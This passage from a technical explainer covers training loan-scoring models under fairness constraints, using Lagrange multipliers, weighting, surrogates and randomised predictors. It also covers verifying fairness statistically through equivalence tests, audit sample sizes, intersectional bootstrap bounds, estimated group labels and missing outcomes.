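which is about 0.032. The lender can defend that figure to an applicant or a regulator, because each part of it comes from a requirement that they can examine. If it chose 0.05 because the number is familiar, B's average score would stay further below A's than either requirement makes necessary.

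## Training a predictor under the constraint

A lender that may not use an applicant's group for predictions can build the constraint into training, which needs only the groups of past applicants. The standard method adds a penalty to the loss, equal to the size of the violation times a multiplier, and raises or lowers the multiplier until the constraint holds.

### One round at a time

Take exact equality of mean predictions, and let the gap be group A's mean prediction minus group B's, so that it can be negative. Training looks for the predictor that minimises

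overall loss + μ × gap,

where μ is the multiplier. Mathematicians call this sum the Lagrangian. Training starts with μ = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the predictor that minimises the sum at the current μ.
2. Measure the gap that this predictor leaves.
3. Add η × gap to μ, where η is a step size.

The multiplier μ rises while A's mean is higher than B's, so the next fit gains more from lowering A's scores and raising B's. If a fit overcorrects, the gap turns negative and μ falls. μ stops changing only when the gap is zero.

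To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the predictor may still use the group and that each fit changes only the constant added to each group's scores. At a given μ, the best shifts are −μ/1.2 in A and +μ/0.8 in B. With η = 0.24, every round then halves the gap:

| Round | Multiplier | Shift in A | Shift in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.036 | −0.030 | +0.045 | 0.075 |
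| 3 | 0.054 | −0.045 | +0.068 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.063 | −0.053 | +0.079 | 0.019 |
| Limit | 0.072 | −0.060 | +0.090 | 0 |

The limit is the same pair of shifts that the lender would have chosen for its finished model.

For squared loss, the fitting step is ordinary least squares with altered outcomes. Completing the square shows that the fit lowers every outcome in A by μ/1.2 and raises every outcome in B by μ/0.8. At μ = 0.072, a repaid loan counts as 0.94 in A and 1.09 in B. The lender can train on these altered outcomes without giving the model the group as a feature. If the features predict the group with only 80% accuracy, the multiplier μ must rise to 0.205 to close the gap, because closing it then adds almost three times as much loss.

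Many training programs instead use a penalty with a fixed weight, such as λ × gap². For the lender, this leaves a gap of 0.036/(0.24 + λ), which is 0.029 at λ = 1 and 0.0035 at λ = 10, and is not zero for any finite λ. This is because the slope of a squared penalty shrinks with the gap, while a term with a multiplier of 0.072 has the same slope at every gap. Generali Lince and colleagues prove a similar result for their Wasserstein penalty on whole distributions, where the difference between two paired predictions vanishes only as the weight goes to infinity.

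Choosing a fixed weight also takes trial and error. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) compared penalties with explicit constraints, using income and law school data. On the law school data, a heavier penalty did not always reduce unfairness. With an explicit constraint, enforced by a different algorithm (sequential quadratic optimisation), the trained models met the specified limit.

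### Multipliers for a ceiling, an equality and a tolerance

A ceiling ζ on a group's loss needs one multiplier, λ, which can't be negative. Each round adds η × (L(a) − ζ) to λ, then sets λ to zero if the result is negative. A group whose loss stays under the ceiling therefore has no effect on training.

Exact equality also needs one multiplier for each equation, but the multiplier can be positive or negative because training has to correct a gap in either direction. The lender's multiplier is +0.072. It would be −0.072 if we had defined the gap as B's mean minus A's.

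A tolerance of ε imposes two inequalities, gap ≤ ε and −gap ≤ ε, each with its own nonnegative multiplier. Once training converges, at most one multiplier is positive, because the gap can't equal both ε and −ε. With ε = 0.05, the lender's multipliers end at 0.048 for the first inequality and 0 for the second. If the unconstrained model's gap had been 0.04, both multipliers would be zero and training would return that model.

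The final multiplier is the slope, without its minus sign, of the curve that gives the added loss at each tolerance ε. The lender's curve is 0.24 × (0.15 − ε)², so its multiplier is 0.48 × (0.15 − ε). This is 0.072 at exact equality, 0.057 at the tolerance of 0.032 that the lender derived from its other commitments, and 0.048 at ε = 0.05. Moving from exact equality to a tolerance of 0.01 would therefore lower the overall loss by about 0.0007. The lender gets this figure without retraining at the new tolerance.

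*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) explains that the slope is exact for convex problems with a smooth cost curve, such as this one. For neural networks the slope is approximate, and it becomes more accurate as the network becomes flexible enough to match the best possible predictor.

### A ceiling becomes a set of weights

For bounded group loss, each fit is ordinary training with weighted examples. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues minimise

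overall loss + Σ λₐ × (L(a) − ζₐ),

with one term for each group a. The overall loss gives each of n people a weight of 1/n, and L(a) gives each of the nₐ members of group a a further weight of 1/nₐ. Multiplying everything by n, we find that a member of group a has the weight

1 + λₐ/rₐ,

where rₐ is the group's share of the data. If the lender's multipliers are 0.2 for B and 0 for A, the members of B get a weight of 1 + 0.2/0.4 = 1.5 and the members of A keep a weight of 1. The total weights are then 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A, so the lender trains as if the two groups were the same size. Most training software accepts weights, so the lender can keep its existing method and change only the weights between rounds.

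A ceiling never gives anyone a weight below 1, so a worse prediction never lowers the training objective. Accuracy parity can give weights below 1, because its Lagrangian adds μ × (L(B) − L(A)) to the overall loss. Members of B then have a weight of 1 + μ/0.4 and members of A a weight of 1 − μ/0.6. In the lender's case, B's loss can't go below 0.19, so closing the last part of the gap means raising A's loss, which adds 0.6 to the overall loss for each unit of gap closed. The multiplier is therefore 0.6 and A's weight is zero, so errors in the predictions for A have no effect on the training objective.

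The weights can become negative, so that training rewards errors. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) proves that accuracy parity requires negative weights whenever some unequal model has a lower error on its worst group than the most accurate equal model has overall. For the lender both errors are 0.19, which is why A's weight stops at zero. The paper suggests that the need for negative weights may be connected to levelling down. With squared loss, a negative weight also leaves the loss without a minimum unless something limits the size of the predictions.

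### When two models tie

Suppose that the lender sets a loss ceiling of 0.195 for both groups and has only two useful models. The current one has losses of 0.16 in A and 0.20 in B, and the one retrained for B has losses of 0.17 and 0.19. The weighted losses of the two models are equal when the multiplier λ is 0.2. Below 0.2, the fit returns the current model, whose loss in B is above the ceiling, so λ rises. Above 0.2, it returns the retrained model, whose loss in B is below the ceiling, so λ falls. With a step size of 12, λ rises by 0.06 a round to 0.24 and then alternates between 0.18 and 0.24 indefinitely.

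Agarwal and colleagues solve this by returning a randomised predictor, which picks one of the models from all the rounds at random and uses its prediction. An even mixture of the lender's two models has expected losses of 0.165 in A and 0.195 in B. It meets the ceiling exactly, and its overall loss of 0.177 is slightly below the retrained model's 0.178.

If the lender randomises between the two models, two identical applicants can get different scores. With squared loss, the lender can avoid this by averaging the two models' scores for each applicant. Because squared error is convex, averaging gives neither group a higher loss than the mixture does. It also leaves each group's mean prediction unchanged, so it preserves equal mean prediction.

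Averaging two models that satisfy demographic parity can produce a model that violates it. Suppose two models each give a score of 0.2 to half of every group and 0.8 to the other half, so each satisfies demographic parity. Both give the high scores to the same members of group A, but to opposite halves of group B. After averaging, half of A still has a score of 0.2 and half has 0.8, but everyone in B has 0.5, so the two groups have different score distributions.

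### What the guarantees promise

Agarwal and colleagues update the multipliers by multiplying instead of adding, a method called exponentiated gradient, and cap their total at B. Training stops when neither a different model nor a different set of multipliers could improve on the current averages by more than a small amount ν. The algorithm then checks the group losses and returns no predictor if any group's loss is still too far above its ceiling.

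This last step matters because a ceiling can be impossible to meet. At the lender's old ceiling of 0.18, B's loss would always be at least 0.01 too high, and without a cap the multiplier would grow indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm either returns a predictor whose overall loss is close to that of the best predictor meeting the ceilings and whose group losses exceed the ceilings by at most a small amount, or returns nothing, in which case no predictor of the chosen type can meet the ceilings. The permitted excess shrinks as a group's sample grows, so the guarantee is weakest for the groups with the smallest samples.

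The bounds in the proof are very loose. On the training data, a returned predictor can exceed a ceiling by up to (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.01, the lender would need B to be about 200 to reduce this excess to 0.005, and with two groups the proof then allows up to 1.8 billion rounds. Agarwal and colleagues report about 3.5 seconds per fit for least squares on 1,000 examples, and at that rate training would take nearly 200 years. The proof shows that training ends but doesn't usefully predict when. The lender will learn more by stopping after a reasonable number of rounds and measuring the group losses directly.

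### Demographic parity at forty cut-offs

Demographic parity is harder to train for than a ceiling on each group's loss, because it constrains the selection rate at every possible cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues make the number of constraints finite by rounding each prediction down to a multiple of 1/N. Their experiments use N = 40, so two groups with two inequalities at each cut-off give 160 inequalities, each with its own multiplier. The rounding adds at most 1/N to the loss.

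The method then replaces each prediction with the answers to N questions of the form "is the score at least z?" With half the squared error as the loss, the penalty for answering yes is z − y. At z = 0.3, the penalty is −0.7 for someone who repaid (y = 1), so a yes reduces the loss, and +0.3 for someone who defaulted (y = 0). The multipliers adjust these penalties by group. If too many people in A score at least 0.3, the penalty for a yes at that cut-off rises for members of A and falls for members of B. This turns the task into yes/no classification with a penalty attached to each answer, which existing software can handle.

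The exact version of this method makes the dataset 40 times larger. A shortcut finds the score with the lowest adjusted loss for each person, then fits a model to those scores by least squares. The shortcut has no guarantee, but each fit took about 3.5 seconds instead of 19, and the results were mostly as good.

The experiments used three datasets, covering income in the US census (48,842 people), law school grades (20,649 students) and violent crime (1,994 communities). Half of each dataset was used for training and half for testing. On all three, the method greatly reduced the largest gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate. Overall loss rose little except on the crime data, where achieving parity increased it more. On the tasks with squared loss, the method did better than a linear model with zero correlation between the prediction and the group.

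On the tasks with logistic loss, the older method from 2018 did slightly better, although the difference was statistically significant only on the full income dataset. This is surprising because the older method equalises selection rates at a single cut-off, while the new one was designed to equalise them at every cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this result to the shortcuts they took. The experiments cover only demographic parity, so they don't test the algorithm for bounded group loss.

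### Why equality needs stronger assumptions

Most theory of constrained training assumes that some predictor satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The retrained model does this for a ceiling of 0.195, since its largest loss is 0.19. If estimation error or a slightly inflexible model changes that loss by 0.001, the predictor still meets the ceiling. Exact equality leaves no room, so any such error violates it.

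Barthakur and Chamon replace this condition with a stronger one. The available models must be able to produce every small deviation from equality, in every direction, in both the population and the sample. The lender's models meet this condition because the lender can shift scores to make the gap 0.001 or −0.001. With several equations, the models must also be able to produce every combination of small deviations.

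This condition fails if the lender compares both groups with the overall average and treats the comparisons as separate equations. A's mean is 0.06 above the overall mean and B's is 0.09 below it. Weighted by group size, these deviations must cancel (0.6 × 0.06 = 0.4 × 0.09), so each determines the other. Barthakur and Chamon's formulation of demographic parity has the same redundancy whenever the groups don't overlap and cover everybody. Leaving out one group's equation removes the redundancy without changing what the constraints require.

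Even when the condition holds, the bound on the error contains an extra term for equalities. An ideal predictor may satisfy an equality exactly, while the closest neural network misses it slightly. The extra term depends on how far the network's parameters would have to move to restore equality, and on how much the predictions would change during that move. For inequalities, training with a slightly lower limit can avoid this term, but an equality cannot be made stricter.

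The theorem about the algorithm concerns the average value of the Lagrangian over all rounds, so the theory also doesn't guarantee that the last model of a training run satisfies the constraint.

### Exact equality or a very small tolerance

Since a tolerance leaves some room, one might replace equality with a tolerance of, say, 0.0001. Barthakur and Chamon warn that a very small ε can make the problem numerically unstable. Whether it does depends on how one writes the constraint. Their example puts a limit on a squared violation. In the lender's case this would be gap² ≤ ε², and the multiplier would be 0.24 × (0.15 − ε)/ε:

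| Tolerance | Multiplier, squared constraint | Multiplier, two inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.067 |
| 0.0001 | 360 | 0.072 |

The squared version needs a very large multiplier for the same reason that a squared penalty never reaches zero. The version with two inequalities doesn't need one here, and its multiplier approaches the one for exact equality. Barthakur and Chamon show that, in general, as ε goes to zero, the difference between the two multipliers of a tolerance plays the same role as the single multiplier of an equality.

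They confirmed this on COMPAS by training logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, with race as the protected attribute, on each of ten random splits of the data. The predictor had to give every racial group the same rate of positive predictions, either exactly or within a tolerance. Exact equality left the smallest gap between the highest and lowest group rates on the test data. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave comparable results, with final multipliers indistinguishable from those for equality. With a tolerance of 0.01, both the gap and the multipliers were noticeably different.

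The paper concludes that these results show how hard it is to select a tolerance, and that enforcing equality directly avoids the difficulty. The first conclusion doesn't follow from the results. A tolerance of 0.01 permits a larger gap than a tolerance of zero, so anyone who chose it should expect a larger gap. A tolerance of 0.0001 is almost the same as requiring exact equality, since the training set has about 4,320 people and 0.0001 of that is less than half a person.

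Exact equality needs half as many multipliers as equality within a tolerance, and a developer who wants no gap doesn't have to guess which ε is small enough. But enforcing exact equality still means choosing a tolerance, ε = 0. The experiment can't determine whether zero is the right choice, because that depends on what else the predictor has to achieve.

### When training uses a stand-in for the decisions

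Suppose a lender wants equal approval rates at a cut-off of 0.5. A small change in the model's parameters usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the approval rates stay the same and give the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Developers therefore replace each 0/1 decision with a smoother quantity, called a surrogate, so the constraint enforced in training often differs from the one the lender specified.

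A surrogate changes which gap the algorithm measures. The tolerance ε only limits how large that gap may be, so setting ε to zero doesn't correct a bad surrogate.

The simplest surrogate is linear. It replaces the decision with the raw score minus the cut-off, so the constraint requires equal average differences instead of equal approval rates. Suppose each group has ten applicants. In one group, nine score 1 below the cut-off and one scores 9 above it. In the other, nine score 1 above and one scores 9 below. The average difference is zero in both groups, so the surrogate gap is zero, but the approval rates are 10% and 90%.

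*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) showed that many existing surrogates have this defect. A model can satisfy the relaxed constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair". *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces much of this problem to people whose scores are far from the cut-off. When a surrogate has no upper or lower limit, a few such people can outweigh everyone else, as the single applicants did in the two groups of ten.

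A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, limits each person's influence. In the same example, it gives average values of 0.34 and 0.66, a gap of 0.32. That is better than zero but far from the true gap of 0.80. If we first multiply the distances by 10, the curve becomes almost a step and the surrogate gap is 0.80.

Khatti and colleagues tested how much this scaling matters. They required the lower selection rate to be at least a fraction δ of the higher one, as in the four-fifths rule, and compared δ with the trained model's actual ratio. Without scaling, models trained with a sigmoid fell well short of the required ratio, while those trained with a steeper surrogate the team designed came close. When the distances were multiplied by 50, models trained with either surrogate met the target almost exactly. These results are for the training data, and the test results were similar.

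They also give a condition under which a surrogate can be trusted. Suppose that every person's surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, on the correct side of the cut-off. If the surrogate gap is at most ε, they state that the true gap is at most ε + γ. This bound is slightly too small. Suppose that two thirds of one group have a surrogate value of 0.6 and the rest have 0, while everyone in the other group has 0.4. Both averages are 0.4, so ε = 0 and γ = 0.4, but the selection rates are 67% and 0%. The correct limit is

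(ε + γ)/(1 − γ),

which is 0.67 in this example. When γ is small the correction hardly matters. With ε and γ both at 0.05, the limit is 0.105 instead of 0.10. In either form, the result supports their advice to scale a surrogate so that its values lie closer to 0 or 1.

Maheshwari and Perrot use a smooth loss to adjust the model, but update the multipliers with the gap in the actual decisions. If the smooth loss is misleading, the gap remains and the multipliers keep changing. The method has no formal guarantee. With linear models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the average gap on test data stayed at or below the tolerance at every setting they report, though an individual group could still have exceeded it. They also adapted an image model that predicts gender, with race as the protected attribute. The average deviation from demographic parity fell from 0.045 to 0.011, and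 accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0%.

Equal mean prediction and bounded group loss with squared error don't need a surrogate, because both averages change smoothly with the model's parameters. This is a practical reason to use them when the prediction is a number, such as a premium, but not to substitute them for a constraint on approvals when the lender cares about approvals.

### Signs that training has failed

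If the multiplier jumps up and down, the step size is often too large. If the lender used η = 0.96 instead of 0.24, the multiplier would alternate between 0 and 0.144, and the gap would alternate between +0.15 and −0.15. Any larger step would make the swings grow. A smaller step size fixes this. If the multiplier still hovers around one value while the fitted model switches back and forth, two models are tied, as under the ceiling of 0.195. Noise can produce a similar pattern when the program measures the gap on a few examples at a time, so Maheshwari and Perrot recommend larger batches.

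A multiplier that keeps growing usually means that no available model meets the constraint. The lender should then loosen the constraint or look for better features, since more rounds won't help.

A near-constant predictor can go unnoticed because it satisfies the constraint. Barthakur and Chamon prescribed the rate of positive predictions for every group. At a rate of 0.5, training on COMPAS settled after about 400 passes through the data, with the same accuracy as under ordinary demographic parity. A rate of 0.9 was much harder to meet because only about 46% of the people in these data reoffended. Training took more than ten times as long, never met the stopping rule, and produced a model that gave everyone the same decision.

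One model trained by Khatti and colleagues may also give nearly everyone the same prediction. They trained it on the US income data under two fairness constraints at once and report that it satisfied both to within 0.001. Its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 81.4% and 84.6% under either constraint alone. Only about a quarter of the people in these data have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate. It would also satisfy both constraints, since it would select nobody in any group. Comparing the trained model with the best constant prediction, or checking how much its scores vary within each group, would show whether this happened.

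A randomised predictor can meet a constraint that none of its component models meets. At η = 0.96, the lender's training alternates between two models, one with a gap of 0.15 in A's favour and the other with a gap of 0.15 in B's. An even mixture of the two has an expected gap of zero. The gaps nearly cancel out over many applicants if the lender draws a model separately for each applicant, but if it draws one model for a whole month, every month has a gap of 0.15. The mixture also adds 0.0108 to the overall loss, twice as much as a single model with equal means adds. The lender should therefore record the gap of each component model as well as that of the mixture, and use a single model or averaged scores wherever these meet the constraint.

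## Verifying the criterion from a sample

Training keeps the gap small among past applicants, but the criterion applies to everyone the lender will score. The lender can only estimate the gap in that population from a sample.

### Why no sample can show a gap of zero

Suppose the mean prediction among 1,000 new applicants is exactly the same in both groups. A population with a true gap of 0.001 could easily have produced that sample. More data would rule out smaller and smaller gaps, but never every nonzero gap. A sample can therefore support the claim that the gap is at most 0.05, but not the claim that it is zero.

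*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about equalized odds and adds that exact equality can be unattainable even within the sample. If a sample contains two defaulters from one group and three from another, the possible approval rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. The rates match only if the lender approves all five people or none.

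Sampling is sometimes unnecessary. A rule that gives everyone the same score has a gap of zero by construction, and an insurer can calculate the average premium of its current customers exactly. Sampling error matters when the criterion also covers people the company has not yet scored, such as next year's applicants.

### Significance and equivalence

Suppose the lender has adjusted its model and allows a gap of up to 0.05 in mean prediction between groups A and B. In a sample of 1,000 new applicants, 600 from A and 400 from B, the gap is 0.03. The variance of the predictions is 0.05 in A and 0.0475 in B. The standard error, which measures how much the observed gap varies from sample to sample, is √(0.05/600 + 0.0475/400) = 0.014.

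A significance test starts by assuming that the true gap is zero. The auditor rejects this assumption if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in 5% of samples when the assumption is true.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the true gap is 0.05 or more, in either direction. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and certifies the model only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. If the true gap is 0.05 or more, the auditor certifies the model in at most 5% of samples.

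| People in the sample | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Certified within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | −0.044 to 0.104 | no | no |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.053 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.023 to 0.037 | yes | yes |

The observed gap is 0.03 in every row. With 100 people, the lender passes the significance test, but this doesn't show that the gap is small, because a true gap of 0.10 would also fit the data. With 1,000 people, the gap differs significantly from zero, but the auditor still can't certify that it is within 0.05. With 10,000 people, the auditor can certify that the gap is within 0.05, even though the evidence that it isn't zero is now overwhelming.

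An equivalence test can never certify exact equality, because no confidence interval fits inside a tolerance of zero. Someone who requires exact equality and wants evidence of it from a sample must choose a tolerance above zero for the audit, even if the developer aims for a difference of zero.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Under a significance test, a model counts as fair until a regulator or an applicant who complains proves otherwise, so a company benefits from having little data. The first step of Colorado's draft test for life insurers works this way.

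An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company, which Huang and Hooker think is right because the company controls the system. They take the method from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two versions of a drug have the same effect. Their audit has three possible verdicts: pass if the interval lies entirely inside the tolerance, fail if it lies entirely outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise. With 100 or 1,000 applicants, the lender would get "insufficient information" and have to collect more data. The auditor must choose the criterion, the tolerance and the method before looking at the data, because choosing them afterwards makes the stated error rates wrong.

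*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) presumes that the gap is within the tolerance, so the regulator has to prove a violation. At the usual 5% error rate, its formal test certifies a violation only if a 95% lower bound on the gap is above ε. If the lender's observed gap were 0.07, the lower bound would be about 0.047 with 1,000 applicants, which is too low to certify a violation, and 0.063 with 10,000, which is high enough. For early warnings, the paper proposes more sensitive tests. These raise more false alarms when the true gap is close to the tolerance, so they are suitable for triggering internal reviews but not fines.

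Whether a company passes can depend more on the tolerance than on the test. All 34 Illinois car insurers failed Huang and Hooker's audit, which required both a price ratio within the four-fifths limit and a gap of at most $18.51 a year, 5% of the average premium. One of them, USAA Casualty, charged about 9.5% more in minority zip codes, with a 90% interval of roughly 8% to 11%. This was well within the ratio limit, so it failed only because its $35 gap exceeded the dollar limit.

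Huang and Hooker also show that the usual standard errors can be wrong when an audit uses regression to adjust for risk. A pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same profile, so the regression's errors reflect its poor fit to the pricing formula, not chance. In the Illinois data, the correct standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. In a separate test of whether the risk factor was standing in for race, the usual formula overstated the standard error about twelvefold. All 34 results became significant only after the correction.

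### How large an audit has to be

The closer the true gap is to the tolerance, the more data the lender needs. Huang and Hooker give a formula for the sample size, which for the lender and an 80% chance of passing becomes

n = 1.25/(0.05 − true gap)².

The lender needs about 3,100 people if the true gap is 0.03, 12,500 if it is 0.04, and 50,000 if it is 0.045. If the true gap is 0.05, no sample is large enough. If it is zero, the formula gives 500, but the chance of passing with 500 people is only 60% because the interval can extend past the tolerance on either side. The lender would need about 690.

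Woodworth and colleagues give a more cautious result for equalized odds. To distinguish a model with no gaps from one with a gap of at least α, with an error probability of at most δ, it is enough to have

n > 16 ln(32/δ)/(α² × p),

where p is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. For the lender p is 0.18, the share of defaulters from either group. With α and δ both at 0.05, n is about 230,000. An ordinary normal approximation needs roughly a tenth as many, but the formula shows what drives the cost. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the sample, and halving the share of the rarest combination doubles it.

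### Gaps on training data and on new data

These calculations assume that the auditor measures the gap on people the developer didn't use to build the model. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compared several methods that impose fairness during training, using COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute. For every method, unfairness differed noticeably between the training data and new data, especially when there was little training data. The Californian income study had a similar problem, with "exact parity" leaving a gap of 0.082 on new data.

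*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives conditions under which a gap in mean prediction between two groups carries over from training data to the population. Neither group may be a vanishing share of the population, and the predictor must not depend too closely on the particular people sampled. A predictor that reveals little about which group those people belong to can still overfit their other features, so limiting that information alone isn't enough.

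A test set also stops being new data once the lender measures the gap on it, changes the shifts and measures again. The lender is then fitting the model to those applicants, so the final audit needs a fresh sample.

### Aiming below the tolerance

A method designed to meet a tolerance will sometimes miss it, because it estimates the necessary adjustments from data. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, study a method that sets a cut-off for each group to keep the difference in approval rates within δ. They prove that, with high probability, the difference exceeds δ by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

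In the simulations with δ = 0, the average gap was 0.066 with 100 training examples, 0.020 with 1,600 and 0.010 with 12,800. With δ = 0.05 and 12,800 examples, the average gap was 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.013. The average gap equalled the tolerance, so about half of the classifiers exceeded it. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a developer who wanted 95% of classifiers to stay below 0.05 would have to aim for an average gap of about 0.029.

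Small groups and privacy protection both require a larger margin. In *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026), the bound on the gap is the tolerance plus two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the square root of the smaller group's sample size. The second comes from random noise added to protect privacy, and is inversely proportional to the sample size itself.

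A developer can guarantee only so small a gap without losing too much accuracy. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) describes a method that keeps the gap within α with a chosen probability, if α is large enough compared with the estimation error. If α is too small, every method with such a guarantee loses a fixed amount of accuracy on some populations.

*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) suggests a practical way to set the margin. The developer splits the data at random, fits the classifier on one part and measures the gap on the other, and repeats this about 100 times. The developer then chooses the smallest margin that keeps a chosen share of the measured gaps, such as 95%, below the tolerance. In tests on real data, this worked except for a slight violation at one small tolerance.

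A margin makes the lender's audit easier. Aiming for a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.04 reduces the sample needed from 12,500 people to 1,400 and adds only about 0.001 to the overall loss.

### Many groups at once

A model can treat women and men equally, and black and white applicants equally, while disadvantaging young black women. Auditors therefore also want to check intersections of groups, but running many tests produces false alarms. If an auditor ran 48 independent significance tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%.

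Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, solve this with the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the audit data:

1. For each group, calculate the difference between its average and a target, such as the overall average.
2. Draw people from the audit data at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. Recalculate every difference.
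3. Record the largest change in any group, after scaling the changes so that the smallest groups don't dominate.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded changes to set a bound for every group, wider for small groups.

Since the method allows for the largest error in any group, all the bounds hold at once in about 95% of large audits. It accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and young women, so it is less conservative than correcting for each test separately. In a simulation with a 90% target, all the bounds held in 84% of trials with 100 people and in about 90% with 1,600. With 1,600 people, the scaling step raised the share of acceptable groups that the method could certify from 38% to 74%.

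Cherian and Candès use a weaker guarantee to flag groups that may be suffering harm, because they consider a false alarm less serious than a false certificate. They limit the expected share of flags that are false to 10%. Among 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, they looked for intersections of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was at least five points above average. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

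They then compared how often defendants with a high-risk rating went on to reoffend. With 90% confidence, the rate was at least 1.87 points higher for black defendants than for white ones. This supports the COMPAS makers' claim that a high-risk rating is no less informative for black defendants. But the method also found that a high-risk rating was less informative than average for women, particularly white women under 25.

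An auditor who gives only one verdict on the whole model can avoid the correction by passing the model only if every group passes an equivalence test. A model with an excessive gap in one group can then pass only if that group passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many groups there are. But a fair model will often fail because some group is too small.

### Small groups

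The size of each group matters more than the total. If the lender's 1,000 applicants were split 90/10 instead of 60/40, the standard error of the gap would rise from 0.014 to 0.023. Suppose an auditor compares one small group with a known reference average, and the group's scores vary as much as B's. The auditor needs about 50 members to certify the group within 0.05 even if the observed gap is zero, and about 320 if it is 0.03.

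*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends confidence intervals instead of single estimates for small groups. An interval at least shows when there is too little data to judge whether the criterion holds. The lender can often narrow the interval by sampling more people from the small group, which doesn't distort the comparison of averages as long as they are picked at random within the group.

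A small company may not have enough people to sample. The American Academy of Actuaries urged Colorado to consider how testing should change for small and fraternal insurers that have too few policyholders of some races. These insurers would nearly always pass a significance test, and an equivalence test would nearly always be inconclusive. Pooling several years of data, or data from several insurers that use the same model, would be better than using either test on so little data.

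### Groups estimated from names and addresses

The Academy also warned that when insurers estimate race from names and addresses, the result of Colorado's test could depend on which census they use and whether they assign each person a single race or a probability for each race.

Mistakes in estimating group membership shrink the measured gap if they are unrelated to the scores, and the lender may lose its certificate once they are corrected for. If the groups are split 60/40 and the estimates are right for 80% of each group, the measured gap is about 58% of the true gap. An observed gap of 0.03 would then mean a true gap of about 0.051, and with 10,000 applicants the corrected 90% interval would run from 0.039 to 0.064.

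*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) finds the same kind of understatement when group labels are randomised to protect privacy. But if a predictor doesn't use the group and the gap between the randomised groups is exactly zero in the population, the gap between the true groups is also zero.

When the lender infers groups from names and addresses, its mistakes usually do depend on the person, and they can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose both groups really average 0.64, but the members of B whom the lender mistakes for A live in richer areas and average 0.70. The other members of B then average 0.625, and the lender measures a gap of 0.02 that doesn't exist. A larger sample doesn't correct either kind of error. To check the estimates, the lender needs a smaller sample in which people have stated their own group.

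### Outcomes that nobody observes

An auditor can measure average predictions without knowing whether the predictions were right. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) uses this to audit groups of people who regularly visit the same places, such as a particular place of worship and a discount supermarket. In its example, a model approves loans for 40% of such a group and 60% of everyone else. The auditor can find this gap using only the model's decisions and data on which places people visit.

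Average losses depend on true outcomes, which a lender learns only for the people it accepts. Coston and colleagues warn that evaluating a model on accepted people alone can be highly misleading. In a simpler model with the same base rates as the lender's, half of A and an eighth of B have a 0.9 chance of repaying, and everyone else has a 0.5 chance. If the scores equal these chances, the mean squared error is 0.17 in A and 0.23 in B. If the lender accepts only people who score 0.9, it observes a loss of 0.09 in both groups and concludes there is no gap.

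In their experiments, extrapolating the missing outcomes could achieve smaller gaps than giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the rejected ones. With either method, the lender has to assume that its past decisions didn't depend on unrecorded signs of whether an applicant would repay. It could avoid this assumption by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

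Outcomes can also be missing because nobody has collected them yet. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that predicts the missing outcomes and combines them with the known ones, so that data from people whose outcomes are missing still makes the estimate more precise.

A ceiling on a group's loss also needs room for sampling error. The lender's tolerance of 0.032 puts B's loss exactly at the ceiling of 0.205, so about half of all samples would give a loss above it, and no sample size would make a certificate likely. If B's true loss were 0.200 and its squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, certifying that B meets the ceiling from an observed loss of 0.200 would require about 4,300 members of B with known outcomes.

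### After deployment

A certificate applies to the population that the auditor sampled. Suppose group A averages 0.64. Half of group B are returning customers, who average 0.70, and half are new customers, who average 0.52, so B averages 0.61 and the gap is 0.03. If an advertising campaign raises the share of new customers in B to two thirds, B's average falls to 0.58 and the gap doubles to 0.06, although the lender hasn't changed its model.

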